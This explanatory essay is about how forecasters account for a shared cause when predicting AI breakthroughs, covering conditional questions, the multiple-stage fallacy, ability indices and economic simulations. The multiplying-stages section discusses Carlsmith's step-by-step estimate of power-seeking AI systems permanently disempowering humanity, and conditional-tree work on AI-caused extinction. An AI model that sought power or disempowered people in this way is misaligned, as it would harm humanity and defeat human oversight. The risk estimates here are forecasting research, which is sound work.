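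Distrust of company claims is a better-supported explanation. Todd found that company leaders' predictions were fairly accurate if what they promised within six months was instead expected within six to eighteen. Anyone who dismissed the predictions completely would therefore have forecast too little progress, and some LEAP panelists did dismiss Hassabis. But forecasters could not have known in 2025 that these claims would hold up much better than those of the 1960s.

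Misjudging the speed of one trend seems to explain the AI misses best. It explains why forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were wrong in the same direction, and why Todd's forecasts improved after he updated his view of the trend. Caution about company claims probably made the mistake worse. No forecast discussed here shows directly that people neglected a shared cause, but none included the question that would reveal it.

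### Questions that would separate the explanations

The clearest evidence would come from asking the same people about two breakthroughs separately and then together. In the opening example, someone who treats two breakthroughs as unrelated should put the chance of both at 0.31², or about 0.10, while someone who takes account of the capability should say

0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.1² ≈ 0.20

People who have misjudged the trend, or who distrust the companies, would give each breakthrough a low probability but would still think the chance of both is much higher than the product of those two probabilities. Anchoring can also raise the joint estimate, as it did in Bar-Hillel's gambles, so researchers should also ask how likely the second breakthrough would be if the first had happened.

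Forecasters may also have good reasons to think the link between general AI progress and a particular application is weak. LEAP asked its panelists what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in driverless cars in 2027. One panelist, Mayland, said 2.2%, while the expert median was 7.3%. He thought other panelists expected a strong correlation between AI progress and driverless cars. In his view, AI's capabilities can improve quickly but be deployed slowly, because companies have to expand city by city under different regulations. A researcher who saw only his number might conclude that he had overlooked the connection.

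Forecast revisions after a first breakthrough could also help. In the 2025 survey that asked about the Millennium problems, the median expert also predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 25% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while superforecasters predicted 45%. If LEAP repeated the drug question now, the answers could show whether the panelists most surprised by the Navier–Stokes proof had raised their drug forecasts most.

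That comparison would be hard to interpret because other news arrived at the same time. In 2025 some panelists argued that AI-discovered drugs would be slow to reach the market because none seemed to have entered a Phase 3 trial. Insilico's trial of rentosertib began in the same month as the Navier–Stokes proof, so a panelist who became more optimistic about drugs could have been responding to either. To avoid this problem, researchers could ask panelists before the next breakthrough how much it would change their other forecasts, then check whether they revised them by that much.

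## How forecasters account for a shared cause

Forecasters can account for a shared cause by including it explicitly in the calculation. They can forecast the capability before its results, estimate each result with and without the capability, or derive many outcomes from one uncertain level of ability. Nobody seems to have designed any of these methods for a list of AI's benefits. A few writers on elections and the risks of AI have described nearly the same error, that of treating linked steps as unrelated. The methods developed for other purposes reduce this error only as a side effect.

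### The capability before its results

A forecaster who first estimates the probability of the general capability has to judge how astonishing it is only once, however many results would follow. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took this approach in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He wanted to estimate the year in which transformative AI will arrive. The AI he had in mind was PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, which could do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology.

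Karnofsky's PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) could be one system or a collection, with some systems writing papers, others designing blueprints and "manager" systems dividing up the work. Karnofsky argues that innovation is limited by the number of human minds, which grows slowly. PASTA could copy itself, and the copies could look for cheaper ways to make more copies. A forecaster who accepts this argument doesn't need a separate one for each field of science. The argument still holds if AI abilities are separate, as long as developers build all of them. But a collection is complete only when its last part works, so in that case the forecaster has to ask how closely progress on the parts is linked.

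Karnofsky expected many readers to find such forecasts too wild. In a companion essay, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he suggests that people who react this way usually have in mind some simple view that makes the claim very unlikely. For example, a founder may argue well that a startup will be the next Google, but almost no startups become anything like Google, so the founder needs a lot of evidence.

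Karnofsky himself claimed that PASTA had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He compares this claim with several starting points. One is that if civilization might last billions of years, the chance that any given century is the most important is below 1 in 10 million. He replies that we live near the start of that history and in a time of unusually fast change, which raises the chance to about 1 in 1,000. He accepts that this is still about a hundred times too low for his claim, so he needs more evidence.

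Another starting point uses only how long people have tried to build such AI without success. In the simplest version, Laplace's rule, N years of failure imply that the chance of success in the next m years is

m ÷ (N + m + 1)

This gives about 19% for the 15 years after 2021, counting from 1956. The report that Karnofsky cites makes more cautious assumptions and puts the probability of artificial general intelligence at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky describes these figures as not much lower than his own. That description is fair for 2036, but his figures for 2060 and 2100 are more than three times as high.

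Economic growth provides a third comparison. Growth of a few percent a year for two centuries makes a sudden explosion look unlikely, and Karnofsky says this makes him especially skeptical of dates before 2036. Over a much longer period, growth has accelerated, and one projection of that trend implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. None of these comparisons involves judging cures or materials one at a time, so a forecaster who uses them counts the wildness of the claim as a reason for doubt only once.

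The definition of the capability can make this method overcorrect. If PASTA can do everything that research requires, rapid progress follows almost automatically, so all the doubt should be about whether PASTA will exist. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky says the weakest point of his argument is the possibility that AI automates only 99% of what research needs. If people still had to do the last 1% at today's speed, one step after another, research could become at most 100 times faster. A forecaster who defines the capability more modestly will find it more probable but has to be less confident that rapid progress will follow.

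Forecasters still have to estimate the probability of the capability, and extending current trends task by task may give too low a figure. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters who do this will underestimate the "pace, breadth, and impact" of progress because they leave out tasks that AI cannot yet do. The specialists in the opening example made a similar mistake when they judged their own fields without accounting for the machine.

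Erdil's main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. About 20% of tasks by wages were exposed to automation by language models, automation would pay for itself in perhaps 23% of those, and each automated task would become about 17.6% more productive. Multiplying gives

0.2 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.008

or a gain in output of about 0.8% over ten years, close to Acemoglu's published 0.7%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of the language models of the time, but not for whatever AI exists ten years later. A 2016 table of what AI could do, which he reproduces, included neither programming nor mathematics.

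Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. AI developers had already trained models with more computation than that, but they lacked a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find such a method, while people had so far used up to about 10^30. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 factors of ten in between. If people's total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those factors, which gives a 20% chance of finding such a method by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but argues that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse learning method with more computation.

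The history shows that trend-based forecasts can miss whole kinds of ability, but not that brain-based estimates are accurate. Erdil himself thinks trends are often more reliable for tasks AI can already do. The long-range forecasts of PASTA are too recent to score.

### Forecasts with and without the capability

After estimating the probability that the capability C arrives, a forecaster needs two estimates for each breakthrough, one assuming that C arrives and one assuming that it does not. The breakthrough's overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each case, as in the opening example.

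Asking people for the probability of the capability, of a cure if the capability arrives, and of the cure overall can reveal a contradiction. Someone who answers 0.3 to the first question and 0.8 to the second has to give the cure a probability of at least 0.24 overall. If they said 0.1 when asked about the cure alone, they must change at least one of the three answers to be consistent.

When forecasting a list of breakthroughs, it also helps to ask how likely one breakthrough is if the capability arrives but another breakthrough fails. If the answer is well below 0.8, the forecaster probably thinks that the fields share a bottleneck or that the capability comes in degrees. Multiplying the separate estimates would then give the wrong chance for the whole list, even though each estimate assumed that the capability had arrived.

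The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to choose which conditions to ask about. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a conditional tree as a diagram of events, each of which makes a final outcome more or less likely. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Interviewees named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their minds. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen.

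A good question has to be able to change a forecast, and the answer that changes it has to be reasonably likely. One simple measure is the average size of the change, weighted by the probability of each answer. In the opening example, a cure has a probability of 0.31. Learning whether the capability had arrived would change that to 0.8 or 0.1, for an average change of

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.21 ≈ 0.29

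Learning whether one other breakthrough had happened would change the cure's probability by about 0.21 on average. If an event would raise that probability to 0.9 but had only a 1% chance of happening, learning whether it had happened would change the probability by about 0.01 on average, so it would be a poor question to ask.

McCaslin and colleagues compared questions from the interviews with the AI questions that had the most forecasters on two websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times more informative on average (p = 0.025). But the answer to even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

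A question about machines reaching human-level intelligence would remove just 0.14%. These superforecasters may not have seen general capability as a strong cause of extinction, or they may have been so sure of the answer that learning it would tell them little. The most obvious candidate for a shared cause isn't always the most useful thing to ask about. To find out which questions matter for a list of cures, researchers would have to repeat the exercise.

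The study measured how much people expected to learn, and nobody knows yet whether their forecasts will be more accurate. The eight superforecasters also made some judgments in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once questions start to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. Readers can already make similar forecasts in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs the extinction question with each of four indicators.

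Conditional questions can also lead people to link events too closely. If they imagine a far more powerful machine than the question describes, their estimate given C will be too high. If they set the chance of a cure without C at zero, they will treat the first cure as proof that the capability has arrived. In the opening example, a cure should raise the probability of C only to 0.77. A set of questions can miss what matters to some forecasters. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently, so they may not think in terms of the same events.

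### Multiplying stages

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. He divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Step | Probability given earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that makes plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
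| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warned that people may struggle to imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had come true, and so may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. This is almost the same error as ignoring a shared cause, though he was writing about a catastrophe. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate of its probability to more than 10%.

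Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and concluded that Trump's overall chance was about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

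Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People estimate each stage's probability as it looks at the start, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a longer list of stages almost always produces a smaller answer. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90% can't give a ten-stage event more than a 35% chance.

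He adds that even people who know they should update on earlier successes usually update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing one. The table shows how much this matters for the five breakthroughs in the opening example. It compares a forecaster who doesn't update, one who makes half the correct update, as people did on average in the AI assistant experiment described earlier, and one who updates fully.

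| Breakthrough, given all earlier ones | No updating | Half the correct change | Full updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Third | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Fourth | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Fifth | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.098 |

The forecaster who updates halfway understands that the breakthroughs are linked but still ends up with only a quarter of the correct probability.

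Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will tend toward 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He worries that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflects the multi-step format. Soares thinks that if the first few steps happen, some underlying force probably links all of them, so the later steps should have much higher probabilities.

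Carlsmith had also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is only weak evidence that using more steps had not lowered his estimate, because he had deliberately made his versions consistent. Soares's own estimate was about 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he suspected that he had not fully escaped the fallacy himself.

Carlsmith defended the method by arguing that some claims require many separate things to happen. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a very low probability. A forecast with only one or two steps can hide such requirements. He also saw little reason to think that some of his own steps were linked, such as how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make that AI safe.

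When steps share a cause, Carlsmith recommends making that cause a separate step. Silver could have first asked whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. In the opening example, a forecaster who starts with the capability can multiply 0.3 by 0.8 five times to get 0.098. Each 0.8 already assumes the capability, so the forecaster doesn't have to imagine a series of surprises. The chance that all five breakthroughs happen without the capability is too small to matter here, but forecasters may have to add it in other cases.

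The evidence on whether stepwise estimates are accurate is anecdotal on both sides. Yudkowsky chose Silver's article because it had gone wrong. He had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman, who also discussed the idea in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. Under a Facebook post by Kaufman, a former Good Judgment Project forecaster remembered the project's top forecasters using stepwise estimates all the time, with no sign that the estimates were inaccurate.

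People can also take Yudkowsky's advice too far. Someone who has learned to distrust the small numbers that come from multiplying probabilities may set the probability of every later step too close to 1. If the true chance of each breakthrough given the capability is 0.8 and the forecaster uses 0.95, the estimate for all five rises from 0.098 to about 0.23. Naming the fallacy isn't evidence that a particular set of steps is linked, so the forecaster still has to say what the common cause is and how strongly it affects each step.

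### One ability and many scores

When AI systems have already taken the relevant tests, forecasters can estimate the strength of the links from data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried predicting a model's general ability first and its scores on separate benchmarks second. They fitted a straight line to the ability of the best models over time:

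ability = c × release date + d

They then converted ability into benchmark scores with the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. They estimated a separate slope and difficulty for each benchmark. If general ability improves faster than expected, the forecasts for all the benchmarks rise together.

The researchers measured a model's ability by the first principal component of its benchmark scores and, separately, by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They also tried predicting each score directly from the release date or from the amount of computation used in training.

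To compare these methods, they sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They then used each method to predict each group after the first, fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error in predicting the best models' scores across six benchmarks, where a perfect score is 1.

| Measure of ability | Predicting from release date | Predicting from computation |
|---|---|---|
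| None (direct prediction) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| First principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

When forecasts started from the release date, using the principal component reduced the error by about a third. This is the most direct evidence that forecasting a common ability first can improve accuracy. But using the Chatbot Arena rating made forecasts from computation much worse, so adding an ability measure doesn't always help. There were few leading models to test, and some of the forecasts covered only about two months, so the method may not work over ten years.

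Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026, using release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings. For models with the best available tools and instructions, they predicted 87% on a programming benchmark and 66% on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025 seems to have used the same two benchmarks, and the results at the end of that year were 81% and 82%. The predictions were therefore somewhat too high for programming and much too low for cybersecurity. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey made almost the same errors.

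Forecasting benchmarks one at a time can go badly wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five of 15 problems, so each problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points. The experts may have overlooked general progress or misjudged this test. Also asking them to forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index would help distinguish these explanations.

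Pimpale and colleagues designed their method to improve forecasts of what AI agents could do, but it also prevents forecasters from treating scores as unrelated. It can overcorrect when developers train models for one field and the gains don't carry over, because a single ability score would then predict progress in other fields that doesn't happen. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing a single index with several separate factors. According to its full title, structural and predictive tests disagree about benchmarks of economic tasks. A forecaster should therefore test whether an index predicts new scores, even if it fits the old ones well.

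Like Epoch AI's index, the method needs past scores, which nobody has for preventing Alzheimer's. A forecaster would have to guess how much ability prevention requires and, separately, how long the trials would take.

### Simulating many outcomes from the same inputs

A simulation can combine a shared cause with bottlenecks and several outcomes that affect one another. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of how AI could change the economy. The user chooses assumptions such as how much computation full automation requires, how well AI can substitute for people, and how quickly companies can build new factories and data centers. The simulation then links three parts:

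- Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the software.
- More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks, and do the automated ones with more digital workers.
- Automation raises economic output, some of which pays for more chips and research.

In GATE, the same growth in effective compute drives automation, output and investment, so the model accounts for a shared cause even though it doesn't list individual breakthroughs such as cures or materials. Slow tasks can still hold back the rest, and users can add a resource, such as land, whose supply can't grow. In an optional setting, investors are unsure how much computation automation requires and revise their beliefs as they see results, much as a forecaster should after a first breakthrough.

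One run of a simulation shows what follows from one set of assumptions, so to get probabilities, a forecaster has to run it many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and count how often each outcome happens and how often they happen together. Within each run, the shared inputs must stay the same for every outcome. In 1,000 runs of the opening example, all five breakthroughs happen about 98 times if the forecaster decides once per run whether the capability has arrived, but only about three times if they decide separately for each breakthrough.

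When Carlsmith put low and high estimates into his six steps, the overall risk ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing each step's probability at random from a range of values gave a somewhat narrower range, but he noted that this failed to capture some kinds of correlation. If the same mistaken belief makes the estimates for several steps too low, drawing each one separately lets the errors cancel when they should add up.

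Simulations can also exaggerate the effect of a shared cause. GATE reduces improvements in software to one dimension and automates a fixed set of tasks by a simple rule. Epoch AI acknowledges that real tasks differ in other ways, such as whether they are manual or mental, and that new tasks may appear. If robots improve much more slowly than software, a model with only one measure of progress will predict too much automation of physical work. Similarly, a simulation of medical breakthroughs could derive every cure from the same ability score and leave out the patients each cure still needs for its trials.

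Epoch AI offers GATE as an early tool for exploring scenarios, and nobody can yet check its results for an economy in which AI does most of the work. But forecasters can find out which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time. If a small change in how easily AI replaces people turns modest growth into explosive growth, the forecast depends mainly on that assumption, however many times they run the simulation.
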